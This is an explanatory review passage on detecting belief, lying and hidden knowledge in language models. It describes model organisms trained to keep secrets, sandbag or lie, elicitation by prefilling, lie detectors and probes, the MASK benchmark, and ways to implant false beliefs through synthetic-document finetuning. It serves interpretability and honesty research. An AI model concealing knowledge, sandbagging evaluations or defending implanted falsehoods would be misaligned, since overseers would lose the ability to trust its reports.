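This definition doesn't require intent, so it also covers faults like the misplaced threshold that made one small model answer YES 1,200 times. *Lying* is a narrower term, which *Did you lie* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, UK AI Security Institute, 2026) defines as making a false statement while believing it to be false. Its definition doesn't require an intention to deceive either, although everyday usage usually does.

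It is hard to tell role-play from concealment by reading a model's activations, because the right answer may be present in both cases. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) notes that a common type of deception probe often flags fiction and harmless role-play as deception. Researchers train these probes by telling a model to be honest or deceptive and comparing its activations.

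With an ordinary model, nobody can be sure which row of the table a wrong answer belongs in. Researchers therefore use *model organisms*, which are models trained to show a behaviour so they can study it. If researchers train a model to hide the word "gold", they know what a good elicitation method should find.

### Quirky models

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023), Mallen, Brumley and colleagues trained 96 models, one for each combination of eight base models and 12 tasks. Each learned to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned Alice and to make a systematic mistake when it mentioned Bob. On the addition task, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so he accepts 21 + 33 = 64 and rejects 21 + 33 = 54.

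The main test was whether probes trained on Alice's easy questions could find the right answers to Bob's hard ones. This imitates a situation in which people can check a model's answers only on easy questions and can't trust it on hard ones. Mallen and colleagues scored each probe by

share of the gap recovered = (probe's AUC − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

A probe trained on correct labels in Alice's prompts set the ceiling, an AUC of 0.87, and one trained on Bob's labels in Bob's prompts set the floor, 0.53. The best probe had an AUC of 0.79, which recovers about 75% of the gap. When probes didn't have to generalize from easy questions to hard ones, the best probe recovered 89%.

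Training a probe on Alice's prompts did not guarantee that it would follow the truth rather than the model's output, because on those prompts the model outputs the correct answer. Jayabahu's ally-only probes had the same ambiguity. In the quirky models, probes on the middle layers mostly followed the truth, while probes on later layers sometimes followed the output. Mallen and colleagues therefore chose the earliest layer whose probe did nearly as well as the best layer's probe.

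Contrast-consistent search recovered 54% of the gap when trained on Alice's easy questions, but only 15% when trained as its inventors intended, on all the questions. Its failures were fairly harmless, because it rarely switched to predicting Bob's answers.

These models are arguably closer to role-playing than to concealing knowledge. Some prompts are about whether Bob *thinks* a certain city is a capital, so a model that reports Bob's mistake has answered correctly. The experiments show that the right answer can remain readable while a model outputs a different one, but not how a model represents something it has learned to deny knowing.

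### Models that keep a secret

Cywiński and colleagues trained three kinds of secret-keeping model:

- The *Taboo* model gives hints about a secret word but never says it.
- The *User Gender* model answers as if every user were a woman, or in another version a man, and says that it doesn't know the user's gender.
- The *Side Constraint* model follows an encoded instruction in the prompt, such as to reply in Polish, and won't reveal what the instruction says.

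Each Taboo model was trained on conversations that hinted at its secret word but never stated it, so it had to infer the word. The researchers checked that each model had learned its secret by giving it a task that required the secret. For example, they asked the Taboo models for hints without specifying a word. All three kinds of model did about as well as the original model did when its prompt stated the secret. Without the secret in its prompt, the original model did little better than chance.

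A smaller language model, the *auditor*, then tried to guess each secret using different elicitation methods. Some methods used only the secret-keeper's text. In *prefilling*, the researcher writes the opening of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and lets the model continue. In a variant, the model writes the user's next message instead of its own. This could reveal the secret if training taught the model to keep it only when speaking as the assistant.

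Other methods read the activations. The *logit lens* takes activations from a middle layer and converts them into token scores, using the step the model normally applies to its final layer. This shows which tokens score highest at that point. A *sparse autoencoder* breaks an activation into a small number of features, many of which people can label.

When the auditor asked about the secret directly, prefilling methods revealed it more than 90% of the time for the User Gender and Side Constraint models. Reading activations also helped the auditor, but less. A model can refuse a direct question without recalling its secret, so on many attempts the activations may not have contained it. Almost no method worked on the Taboo models when the auditor asked directly, partly because training had strongly suppressed the secret word in English. Prefilling worked notably better when the auditor also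 asked for the word in another language.

Prompting therefore did better than reading activations in this test, even though the models had been trained to refuse to reveal the secret. But the activations still contained information specific to the secret. The same readings from the original model didn't help the auditor, except on the Side Constraint task, where the original model could already decode some of the instructions.

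Activation methods can easily be made to look better than this. In a draft of the study, the Taboo and User Gender models were trained only on conversations related to their secrets, which left traces of the secrets throughout their activations and made these methods unrealistically effective on the Taboo model. The researchers fixed this by adding ten times as many unrelated conversations to the training data. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) had earlier found both approaches effective on the first Taboo model, which they presented as a proof of concept.

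### Decoders that put activations into words

The logit lens produces single words, and someone still has to interpret them. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) train language models to answer questions about activations. They record activations from the model under study, insert them in place of some tokens in the prompt of a second model, the *decoder*, and ask it a question such as "What is the secret word?" The decoder starts as a copy of the model under study as it was before it learned its secret. They train it on about a million examples, including questions about a conversation's instructions and tasks that involve predicting the text before or after a passage. None of the activations used in training come from models that keep secrets.

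The decoder found the Taboo word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method based on activations. On the Side Constraint task it scored 59%, compared with 52%. It also matched or beat the best prompting method on two of the three kinds of secret. However, Karvonen and colleagues report that it often guesses wrongly and gives an answer even when it has little evidence, because they did not train it to express uncertainty. An auditor therefore can't tell from the reply whether a secret word it names is correct.

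A decoder is also a language model with knowledge of its own. If it receives activations from a sentence about Japan and names the yen as the currency, it may have learned from the activations only that the sentence was about Japan. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested this by giving the decoder's base model the original text and no activations. On six sets of questions about topics such as currencies and athletes' sports, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 64% this way, the same as a trained decoder that read activations. Ministral 8B did better with the text alone, averaging 68% compared with 61% for the decoder. Such questions can't show whether a decoder reads what the model that produced the activations knows.

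The researchers then invented people and taught a model facts about them that the decoder had never seen. When the foods, sports and countries were also made up, the decoders got every question wrong. In another test, the researchers used real attributes but shuffled them among the people. A decoder's answers fitted the original pairings, in which names hinted at attributes, better than the shuffled facts the model had learned.

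The researchers also reversed the test by teaching the invented facts to the decoder and not to the model under study. A decoder that reported only the studied model's knowledge should have scored zero. Instead, two kinds of decoder scored between 12% and 50%, depending on the attribute. Each attribute had at most ten possible values, so some correct answers could have been guesses. But a decoder that named invented foods was using its own knowledge, because the studied model had never learned about them.

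Karvonen and colleagues ran a similar test with real attributes assigned to 100 invented people. Their decoders named the right attribute about 14% of the time for the open models and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5, while an untrained decoder did so about 5% of the time for the open models. Better training therefore lets a decoder recover some knowledge that only the other model has. The decoders still missed most of that knowledge, even though the models being decoded could answer more than 80% of open-ended questions about the same facts.

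*Natural language autoencoders*, which researchers at Anthropic introduced in 2026, are designed to tie a description more closely to the activation it describes. One network describes an activation in English, and another reconstructs the activation from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction. For three Claude models, the reconstructions captured about 60 to 80% of the variation in the activations.

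Šekrst and Geld (2026) object in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a description can identify an activation without being true of it. Suppose the first network writes "the user is lying about their age" whenever a user mentions a birthday. The second network could learn to rebuild the birthday activation perfectly from that phrase, even though the description is false.

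Measurements support their argument. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an experiment by Chalnev in which a decoder's descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, although simple probes were better at classifying the same activations. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), 48% of the context words in one decoder's descriptions were grounded in the activations, but only 6% were true of the text. Changing how the studied model was trained raised the share that were true to 44%. Even then, a probe that found as many of the words as the decoder was right about 80% of the time, compared with 44 to 63% for the decoder across several versions.

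Steering doesn't fully establish what a description means. When Anthropic's researchers made their tests look more like real use, the descriptions mentioned being tested less often, and when they made the tests look less like real use, the descriptions mentioned it more often. Šekrst and Geld point out that a state that records only that a prompt looks artificial would respond in the same way. It is therefore better to treat a decoder's description as a lead to check by other methods than as a report of what the model believes.

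### A recognition test

Dingeto avoids free descriptions by borrowing the *Concealed Information Test* from forensic psychology. An examiner shows a suspect the true detail of a crime, such as the murder weapon, among plausible decoys and looks for a stronger bodily response to the true detail. An innocent person has no reason to react to it more than to the decoys.

Dingeto's version shows a model a multiple-choice question and records its activations at the last token of each option. It needs a set of questions that the model has answered correctly when it had no reason to hide anything. For each one, Dingeto subtracts the average activation of the wrong options from the activation of the right one. The average of these differences is the *recognition direction*, w. On a new question, each option with activation x scores

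r = x · w,

and the option with the highest score counts as the one the model recognises. Here is an invented example with two-number activations and w = (2, 1).

| Option (invented activations) | Activation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Canberra | (3, 1) | 7 |
| Sydney | (1, 2) | 4 |
| Melbourne | (1, 1) | 3 |
| Perth | (0, 1) | 1 |

If the model answers "Sydney", the test still picks Canberra. The difference between the two scores, 7 − 4 = 3, is a warning sign of concealment. The difference is zero when the model gives the answer it recognises.

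Dingeto told eight models from five families to contradict what they knew. The test identified the right option with a balanced accuracy of 0.70 to 0.87. On questions the models didn't know, it scored 0.28 to 0.40, close to the 0.25 expected from guessing among four options. Ten known questions were enough to find a good direction in Gemma-2-9B. The signal was strongest in that model's middle layers and faded towards the output, as it sometimes did in the quirky models.

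The test also worked on models that had learned to *sandbag*, or deliberately do badly on evaluations, and on a *password-locked* model, which does well only when the prompt contains a password. It gave a very different result after *unlearning*, which is further training meant to remove knowledge.

| Version of Gemma-2-9B | Recognition of known answers | Questions the model doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
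| Trained to sandbag | 0.85 | 0.30 |
| Password-locked | 0.93 | about 0.30 |
| Before unlearning | 0.85 | |
| After unlearning | 0.39 | 0.35 |

Recognition scores therefore show whether these models conceal knowledge or lack it, which their output can't show because they all give wrong answers. The results were less clear in other tests. Unlearning only cybersecurity reduced recognition in that subject to the level of guessing, but it also lowered recognition from 0.91 to 0.68 in biology and from 0.76 to 0.51 in chemistry. On another model, one unlearning method left recognition at 0.51. Other researchers have recovered much "unlearned" knowledge with a little more training, so a low score doesn't prove that nothing remains in the model's weights.

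To check whether the model uses the recognition direction, Dingeto added it to the activations of a wrong option. Gemma-2-9B then chose that option with a probability of 0.189, compared with 0.005 for random directions. Adding the direction that raises the score of the option's letter in the same place had no effect, so the recognition direction did more than raise that score. The recognition direction can therefore influence a choice, but it usually didn't, and Dingeto could not show that the model needs it.

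An auditor also needs to tell, in each individual case, whether a model is concealing knowledge or lacks it. On this harder task, the recognition signal had an AUC of 0.718 for a sandbagging model, compared with 0.645 for a detector based on the model's outward behaviour. For the password-locked model, the recognition signal had an AUC of 0.892 and the behavioural detector 0.845, and combining them gave 0.929. The password-locked model tended to give its wrong answers with low confidence, which made them fairly easy to spot from its behaviour. The internal signal should help most when a model conceals something confidently.

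The test needs a list of possible answers, so it can't recover an answer nobody thought to include. It also can't show whether unlearning removed the knowledge or the model never had it. Checking for the test's warning sign requires access to an earlier version of the model. A model trained against the readout can defeat it.

### Lie detectors on models with checked beliefs

Finding the right answer in a model's activations doesn't show whether the model is lying. *Did you lie* tests four lie detectors on two kinds of lie. For the first, Cooney and colleagues prompted 31 open models, with 2 billion to a trillion parameters, to give false answers to trivia questions. They kept only the questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. For the second, they trained 13 models to hide something, such as an assumption about the user's gender or the fact that the model deliberately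 did badly on maths questions in English.

The trained models write out their reasoning before they reply, mentioning the hidden belief in the reasoning and denying it in the reply. The researchers discarded examples in which the reasoning showed no clear sign of the belief. They also tested whether the belief affected unfamiliar tasks, such as translating "Yesterday I went to the bakery" into French, where the spelling of "went" depends on whether the speaker is a man or a woman. The models trained on user gender applied the intended gender in 60% of such cases for one base model and 78% for another. On 94% of new maths questions, the maths models reasoned about underperforming.

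Balanced accuracy here is the average of the share of lies a detector flags and the share of honest replies it does not flag, so random guessing scores about 0.5.

| Detector | What it uses | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUC, prompted lies | AUC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | Activations during the reply | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
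| Did-You-Lie probe | Activations as the model answers "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | Probabilities of "yes" and "no" on 50 other questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The figures are medians. All the detectors tended to work better on more capable models when the lies were prompted. The two older detectors did little better than guessing on trained lies.

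Part of the drop seems to come from another misplaced threshold, since the Apollo probe still had an AUC of 0.75 on trained lies but a balanced accuracy of only 0.52. The researchers set each threshold so that the detector flagged 1% of ordinary replies. A better threshold might recover some of the lost accuracy, but finding one would normally require examples of the model lying.

Some of the older detectors seem to fail on secrets like the user's gender whether the model is trained or prompted to hide them. When the researchers used a prompt, the Apollo probe and the unrelated questions still scored about 0.5. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85 on the prompted version, so training does seem to matter for that probe.

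The fourth detector was another language model that read the reasoning and the reply and judged whether the model had lied. It scored 0.82 on the trained models, but this overstates its ability because the researchers had selected examples in which the reasoning revealed the belief. On prompted lies, the judge scored above 0.9 for most of the models but between 0.52 and 0.60 for four older ones, including Llama 3.3 70B, that don't write out reasoning in this way.

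### The circularity of checking a belief

To test a lie detector, a researcher needs examples in which the model believes the opposite of what it says. Establishing that belief is already a form of lie detection, so Cooney and colleagues conclude that researchers can build tests only from lies that some method can already detect. They could check their own models because the models' written reasoning included the belief, and the detector that read this reasoning did best. They would have excluded a model that never wrote down its belief, although people would most want a detector for that kind of model.

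Many earlier test models may not have been lying. If someone trains a model to say that the sky is green, the model may come to believe this, or it may learn to produce "green" after "the sky is" as a reflex. In either case the model isn't lying, so a detector that finds no sign of lying would be right. Cooney and colleagues reviewed seven families of openly available test models and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. For three of the families, the original researchers had checked only that the models behaved as intended. The developers of one sandbagging family noted that their models "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging".

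The evidence that secret-keeping models know their secrets is stronger for some models than for others. A Taboo model might have learned which hints to give without representing the word they point to. The evidence of belief is best for the User Gender models, because they apply the gender in situations they were not trained on. Even so, the version trained to assume that users are women assumed a male user in 23% of the new tests. If a detector didn't find the secret in one of those cases, the model might not have held the belief at the time.

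Asking a test model about its own behaviour doesn't reliably show whether it is concealing knowledge or lacks it. The original Llama 3.3 70B, on which researchers have built many of these models, said it had a hidden objective although nobody had given it one. When asked about four habits it had not been trained to have, it said it had them on 17.5% to 20% of the questions. Two newer Qwen models did so on at most 2.5%.

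Honest answers can be mislabelled as lies too. One benchmark counts a model as lying if it answers a question about hazardous science correctly under neutral wording but wrongly when the request sounds harmful. Cooney and colleagues had a second model check the answers of Llama 3.3 70B. The second model disagreed with the official answer in 34% of the supposed lies, compared with 13% of the honest replies. It makes mistakes as well, but if it is even roughly right, some of the supposed lies were correct and the official answers were wrong.

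These doubts make both high and low probe scores hard to interpret. A probe that scores well on a model trained to give wrong answers may have detected the training rather than a lie. A low score may come from testing the probe on a model that had no knowledge to conceal. Cooney and colleagues think lie detectors could still be useful as one source of evidence in an audit, but they consider current detectors far too unreliable to support a claim like "this model is at least 95% likely not to have a particular goal."

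### Fixing the belief by neutral questions

*The MASK Benchmark* (2025) defines a model's belief as what it says when it has no reason to lie. In each of the benchmark's more than 1,500 examples, a *pressure prompt* gives the model a reason to say something false, for instance by making it the spokesperson for a company with something to hide. The model separately answers three neutral prompts about the same fact. If the neutral answers agree, they count as the model's belief, and if they don't, the model counts as having no belief on the matter.

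| Neutral answers | Answer under pressure | Truth | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, yes, yes | No | Yes | Lie |
| Yes, yes, yes | Yes | No | Honest but inaccurate |
| Yes, no, yes | No | Yes | No belief |
| Yes, yes, yes | Avoids the question | Yes | Evasion |

The benchmark therefore scores honesty separately from accuracy. A model that sincerely repeats a misconception loses points only for accuracy, and a more knowledgeable model doesn't score higher on honesty just because it makes fewer mistakes. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) describes six kinds of pressure, including asking a model to defend a falsehood it has already told and asking it to continue a draft that contains one. When the prompt supplies the relevant facts, the benchmark skips the neutral questions and assumes the model accepts those facts.

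MASK is a hard test for probes. The standard deception probe that Natarajan and colleagues tested on Gemma 2 9B had an AUC of 0.374 on MASK's questions about well-known facts, which is worse than guessing. Training the probe with instructions about being dishonest under pressure raised the AUC to 0.697. They chose that probe after seeing how 23 types of instruction performed on the same data, so an auditor should not expect the 0.697 that a well-matched probe might achieve. A probe trained on one kind of deception can miss another, much as truth probes often fail on unfamiliar kinds of statement.

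Neutral questioning can reveal a belief that a model lies about only under pressure, but not one that it denies in every setting. The User Gender model says that it doesn't know the user's gender with or without pressure, so MASK's procedure would find no contradiction and no lie. The evidence that it assumes a gender comes from other tasks, such as giving advice and writing French.

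## Belief measured across many tasks

The French translations that revealed the User Gender model's assumption suggest a broader test of belief. By this test, a model believes a claim to the extent that it acts on the claim in many settings, including ones where nobody mentions it. People who believe a bridge is unsafe say so when asked, but they also take another route, warn their friends and expect the council to close the bridge.

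It is hard to know what an ordinary model believes, so some researchers try to give a model a false belief and then check how widely it affects the model's behavior. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time, and measured each claim's *belief depth*, or how closely it behaves like something the model learned in pretraining. A deeply held claim should affect tasks only distantly related to it, survive challenges, and resemble known truths in the model's activations.

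### Three ways to implant a claim

One of the claims was that the standard temperature for baking cakes is 450°F (about 230°C). The usual figure is 350°F (about 175°C).

The simplest way to implant the belief is prompting, which means stating the claim in the model's instructions. The researchers had another model write 20 prompts, each as convincing as possible, and kept the one that worked best.

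The second method edits the weights directly. It treats part of the network as a store that links subjects to answers, such as "the optimal temperature for cake baking" to "350F". It then calculates a change to the weights that links the subject to "450F" instead. This suits short sentences, so to implant a claim with reasons and consequences, the researchers had to split its story into many small edits.

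*Synthetic document finetuning* (SDF) trains the model on invented documents written as if the claim were true. The researchers start from a description of a world in which bakers use 450°F. A language model then writes 40,000 textbook passages, news articles and other documents set in that world, at a cost of about $80 per claim. The researchers mix these documents with 40,000 ordinary web pages and train the model under study to predict the next token, as in pretraining.

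### Cakes at 450°F

The table gives the cake version of several tests. Slocum and colleagues report most results by type of claim rather than for cakes alone, so the last three columns describe the general pattern.

| Test | Cake version | Prompting | Weight editing | SDF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practical task | Write code for a smart oven | Uses the claim | Mostly ignores it | Uses the claim |
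| Indirect consequence | Advise a commercial bakery on heat safety | Uses the claim | Mostly ignores it | Uses the claim |
| Rough estimate | Estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment | Uses the claim | Mostly ignores it | Uses the claim |
| Self-scrutiny | Answer after a warning that recent training included a falsehood | Often drops it | Rarely holds it | Mostly keeps it |
| Debate | Defend the temperature against another model for four turns | Often drops it | Rarely holds it | Mostly keeps it |
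| Ordinary truth probe | Classify "450°F" and "350°F" as answers | Mostly reads 450°F as true | Mostly doesn't | Mostly reads 450°F as true |

The third test works because hotter ovens wear out sooner, so a model that has absorbed the claim should budget more for repairs. In the last test, the probe has to classify the false answer as true and the true answer as false. The main exceptions are *egregious* claims, which contradict basic knowledge. Even SDF often fails to implant these.

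Slocum and colleagues also implanted the cake claim in Qwen3-32B, a model that reasons in writing before it answers. In one transcript, the model considered both 350°F and 450°F, acknowledged that 350°F is common advice, and still chose 450°F. Across six implanted claims, longer reasoning did not consistently weaken the false belief, and the model changed its position partway through at most 10% of the time.

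The published transcripts of the challenges concern a different claim, that Kansas voters approved by 52% to 48% a 2022 amendment removing abortion protections. Voters actually rejected it. After the warning about false training, the prompted model said the amendment had failed, while the SDF model repeated the invented result.

The debate in that transcript was a weak test of the model's belief. The opposing model mostly argued that such a narrow win could not have had such large legal effects, but a narrow win can have the same legal effects as a large one. When a simulated web search instead returned a full account of the truth, the SDF models' belief in the false claims fell substantially. But a search that returned the false account raised the original model's belief in those claims by about as much, so ordinary knowledge is similarly fragile. Belief depth compares an implanted claim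 with ordinary knowledge, so this result doesn't count against SDF.

### Where the measures part

Prompted claims pass the ordinary truth probe and tests of whether the model uses them, but the model often drops them when challenged. A researcher who relied on only the first two kinds of test would conclude that prompting creates beliefs. The probe result is unsurprising, since other truth probes have tracked the answer a model settles on or the answer its instructions prescribe. The challenge result is also ambiguous, because the false claim and the warning are both instructions in the prompt, and the model may drop the claim to obey the warning. Still, it must have kept its original knowledge to give the correct result of the Kansas vote.

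Results also differed between tasks for a model trained with SDF. Slocum and colleagues trained the model to believe that gravity follows an inverse-cube law, under which doubling the distance between two objects divides the force by eight rather than the correct four. The model used the false law when solving physics problems. The false belief also affected its estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. But when the researchers showed the model a text that stated the law and asked what was wrong with the text, it identified the law as false.

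Asking what is wrong with a text hints that something is, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the same hint rarely helped SDF models find falsehoods that were more plausible. The model seems to have kept its old knowledge of gravity alongside the new claim, and the kind of task affected which one it used. We can't say whether it "really" believes the inverse-cube law without specifying which tasks count.

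Direct questions are a particularly poor measure of how deeply a model believes a claim. Models trained on 40,000 paraphrases of a single description did about as well on direct questions as models trained on varied documents, but much worse on tasks that used the claim indirectly. A model can therefore learn to state a claim reliably without connecting it to much else.

The researchers also ran a stricter test of activations. They implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and included 20 other topics on which they implanted nothing. They trained probes to separate truth from falsehood on 59 of the 60 topics and tested them on the one left out. The probes identified most of the implanted falsehoods. They missed all of those about events after the model's original training data ended, where the model had no earlier knowledge for the claims to contradict, and three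 of the five about slightly earlier events.

A probe that picks out an implanted claim may be responding to the style of the synthetic training documents rather than to the model's disbelief. Those documents used words of surprise more often than ordinary web text did, and the probe partly relied on a feature for how normal a text seemed. Training the probes on implanted truths as well as falsehoods reduces this problem, because a probe that detected only synthetic text would misclassify the truths.

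### Beliefs placed in the prompt

SDF needs a new training run for every claim. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to train a single model that would believe any claim placed in a marked slot in its prompt. Each training example put a claim in the slot, followed by a document that took the claim for granted, and the model learned to predict only the document. After training on such examples for thousands of claims, the model should treat whatever the slot contains as true. The researchers included some true claims so that the model would not learn to associate the slot with falsehood.

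They tested the model on claims it had not seen in training. One claim was that New York City is the capital of Canada and is in the Himalayas, and a test question asked for the altitude of Canada's capital. Their *belief rate* is the share of responses that act on the claim without citing the prompt as its source in either the reasoning or the reply. A response that includes "the provided facts say" doesn't count as belief, because the model is following an instruction.

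On simple questions, Qwen3-8B's belief rate was 0.09 before training, 0.65 after training on 100 claims, and 0.86 after training on 10,000. The last two figures may include some responses that cite the prompt, because an appendix gives lower rates for responses that don't, about 0.54 at 100 claims and 0.76 at 4,000. The same language model wrote both the training and test claims. On claims from two public datasets, the rate was lower but still rose, from about 0.16 to about 0.6 over the same range.

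The trained models often treated the claims as their own knowledge and invented support for them. The slot in one version of OLMo-2-7B held the claim that Bill Gates founded Apple in Seattle in 1995. When a user pointed out that Apple was founded in Cupertino in 1976 according to its own history, the model attributed the confusion to an invented 2006 rebranding.

These beliefs held up less well under challenge than those implanted by ordinary SDF. In one test, the user asked about the claim, said that it contradicted reliable sources, and then said that authoritative references stated the opposite. By the end, the original Qwen3-8B still held the false claim in 0.6% of conversations, and the trained version in 47%.

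The method may also work less well on larger models. After training, Qwen3.6-27B acted on about 90% of the claims, but its rate of doing so without citing the prompt was at most 20%, so it had mostly learned to follow the slot.

### Looking for doubt in the activations

A model might act on a claim even when its activations represent the claim as false. Sutradhar and Roger looked for this with the *Jacobian lens*, a refinement of the logit lens. It multiplies a middle layer's activations by a matrix that estimates how changes at that layer would affect the final layer, then converts the result into token scores.

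The researchers counted how many of the top ten tokens were words such as "false", "wrong" or "mistaken", in English or Chinese, and averaged the count over layers 16 to 28. The figures below come from the end of the slot, just after the model has read the claim.

| Version of Qwen3-8B | Claim | Words for falsity in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Original | False | 0.534 |
| Original | True | 0.007 |
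| Ordinary SDF | The false claim it trained on | 0.006 |
| Ordinary SDF | Other false claims | 0.324 |
| Trained to believe the slot | False | 0.013 |
| Trained to believe the slot | True | 0.010 |

The original model's activations mark false claims as false, and training on the slot almost entirely removes this mark. This is some evidence that the trained model isn't internally rejecting the claims. The result holds when the researchers refit the lens to each trained model, so it isn't caused by the lens fitting the new activations badly.

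But the training may have suppressed doubt generally without making the model believe each claim, just as a reader absorbed in a novel stops thinking "false" without believing the story. On another set of false statements, placed in the prompt outside the slot, the original model's count was 1.74 and the trained models' counts were 0.31 to 0.34. Inside the slot, the trained models' counts fell to 0.01 or less.

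The lens also failed to predict which claims the model would defend when challenged. In the model trained to believe the slot, the correlation between a claim's falsity count and how often the model defended it was 0.03. If both measured strength of belief, the model should have defended claims with higher counts less often.

### Training on the measure itself

To stop the model from citing the prompt, Sutradhar and Roger added a stage of reinforcement learning. A response earned a reward of 1 if it acted on the claim without mentioning the slot, and 0 otherwise. On some tests, this raised the belief rate to about the level of ordinary SDF. The share of claims that survived the challenge rose from 47% to 55%.

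The researchers warn that this makes their main measure harder to trust. The reward is nearly the same as the belief rate, and it covers the written reasoning too, so the model may have learned only to stop mentioning the slot. For example, in a failed run with a higher learning rate, the model almost stopped writing out its reasoning, which left it few chances to reveal where its answer came from, and its belief rate reached a perfect 1.0.

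The tests after this stage used different questions from the training, which makes their results slightly more convincing. The improvement under challenge is stronger evidence, because the reward didn't cover those conversations. After this stage, the model also tended to defend claims with higher falsity counts less often, with a correlation of −0.37. This modestly supports the view that the training did more than hide the source.

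### One hidden number behind many answers

When researchers implant a claim in a model, they know what their tests should find. But most of what a model believes was not put there deliberately, and much of it is uncertain. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) ask whether a single number for each case, inferred from some of a model's answers, can predict its other answers. If it can, they argue, "belief" is a useful name for that number.

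They used three kinds of yes-or-no question:

- whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, given a short medical profile
- whether a certain player is the werewolf in a game of Werewolf, where players have secret roles
- which of two conditions in a social science experiment produced the higher average result

Each kind had 500 cases. For each case, the researchers asked nine models for 16 outputs, each in a separate conversation. Three were judgments of probability, one of them a plain number. The other 13 were decisions, such as whether to screen the patient for kidney disease.

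They assume that each case has a hidden number z between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief that the answer is yes. The probability the model states varies randomly around z. The log-odds of a probability p are the logarithm of p/(1 − p). For each decision, the log-odds of choosing yes equal a constant plus a positive multiplier times the log-odds of z. The constant sets how much belief the decision requires, and the multiplier sets how sharply the choice responds to belief.

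As an invented example, suppose the constant is log 16 and the multiple is 2. The odds of screening a patient are then 16 times the square of the odds of disease. If z is 0.2, the odds of disease are 1 to 4, so the odds of screening are 16 × 1/16 = 1, and the model screens half the time. A belief of 0.2 is the decision threshold. If z is one third, the model screens 80% of the time, and if z is 0.1, about 16%.

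The researchers fitted these values on some of the cases. On new cases, they inferred z from the three probability judgments and predicted the 13 decisions, then did the reverse. They scored the predictions by *concordance*, which extends AUC to answers with more than two values. Guessing would score 0.5. The most capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and weaker models scored much lower. Allowing two hidden numbers per case instead of one made no noticeable difference.

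Some of the decisions were the same choice in different words. In one prompt, the rule was to screen if the probability of disease was at least 20%. Another offered a bet that gained 4 points if the patient had the disease and lost 1 point otherwise. If p is the probability of disease, the average gain is 4p − (1 − p), which is positive when p is above 20%. In a third, a missed case was four times as bad as an unnecessary test, which also implies a 20% threshold. Weaker models often needed a higher z to accept the bet than to screen under the equivalent rule. The strongest models treated the versions almost alike. A weaker model that states 30% and refuses the bet may thus have a fairly stable belief but an odd way of turning it into choices.

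For the best models, a single stated probability gave over 90% of the predictive performance of all the other answers combined, counting only concordance above 0.5. For example, if all the other answers together reached a concordance of 0.90 and the stated probability alone reached 0.87, the share would be 0.37 / 0.40, or about 93%. To predict a strong model's choices on such questions, asking for one probability therefore works nearly as well as collecting all the other answers.

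### Whether the stated probability is the belief

In an earlier study, *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) addressed the stricter question of whether a model's stated probability could be the very belief behind its choices. They asked the model for a probability of illness in one conversation and a choice in another, where it could diagnose the illness, rule it out or decline to decide. They made no assumptions about which mistakes the model was most inclined to avoid.

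If the stated probability is the belief, it should reflect everything the model has worked out about the patient that affects its diagnosis. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% chance of illness, and 30 of them are ill, so the probability is perfectly calibrated. Suppose the model also diagnoses illness in 50 of them, and 20 of those are ill, compared with 10 of the other 50. The diagnosed patients are then twice as likely to be ill as the others, even though the model gave them all the same probability. Its diagnoses therefore depend on information that its stated probabilities leave out.

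The second requirement is that when the model states a higher probability of illness, its choices should shift towards those that make more sense if the patient is ill. Yamin and colleagues prove that these two requirements are all that anyone can test from outputs alone without assuming anything about the model's preferences.

They tested GPT-5 (at two levels of reasoning), DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four medical tasks, for 16 combinations in all. All 16 failed the first requirement, most by a small margin. Knowing the choice as well as the probability reduced the error in predicting who was ill by about 15% on average for Llama and by 5 to 6% for the others. In some combinations it brought no improvement, even though a statistical test detected leftover information. Nine combinations clearly passed the second requirement, six were unclear and one failed.

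These failures could occur even if the models hold nothing back. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about each case more than once, and asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in a model's answers for a given case came from differences in the reasoning it had written. So a model may reach one view in the conversation where it states a probability and a slightly different one in the conversation where it makes a choice. The stated probability would then not fully account for the choice, even if it accurately reported the model's view at the time. The hidden-number model allows for this kind of noise, which helps explain why it fits well even though the stricter test fails.

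Yamin and colleagues say that passing the stricter test only leaves open the possibility that the model believes the probability it states. A model that deliberately stated a false probability and then acted on it consistently would also pass.

### A useful description, an inner state or a role

There is a good case that belief is a useful description, at least for strong models answering clear yes-or-no questions. When Smolin and Wilder fitted their statistical model on two kinds of question and tested it on the third, the hidden number still predicted the language models' choices well. Smolin and Wilder say that a sceptic could accept every result and still deny that the language models have beliefs. That may not matter much for predicting what a model will do, but it matters more for knowing whether the model is lying.

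The results are weaker evidence about whether a single inner state produces the answers. Every prompt contained the full case and asked the model to reason before answering. The model may therefore have reached consistent answers by working through the same evidence 16 times, just as two calculators that share no memory agree on 17 × 23. A more direct test would find activations that track the hidden number and steer them. If those activations hold the belief, a single change to them should shift the stated probability, the bets and the screening decisions together.

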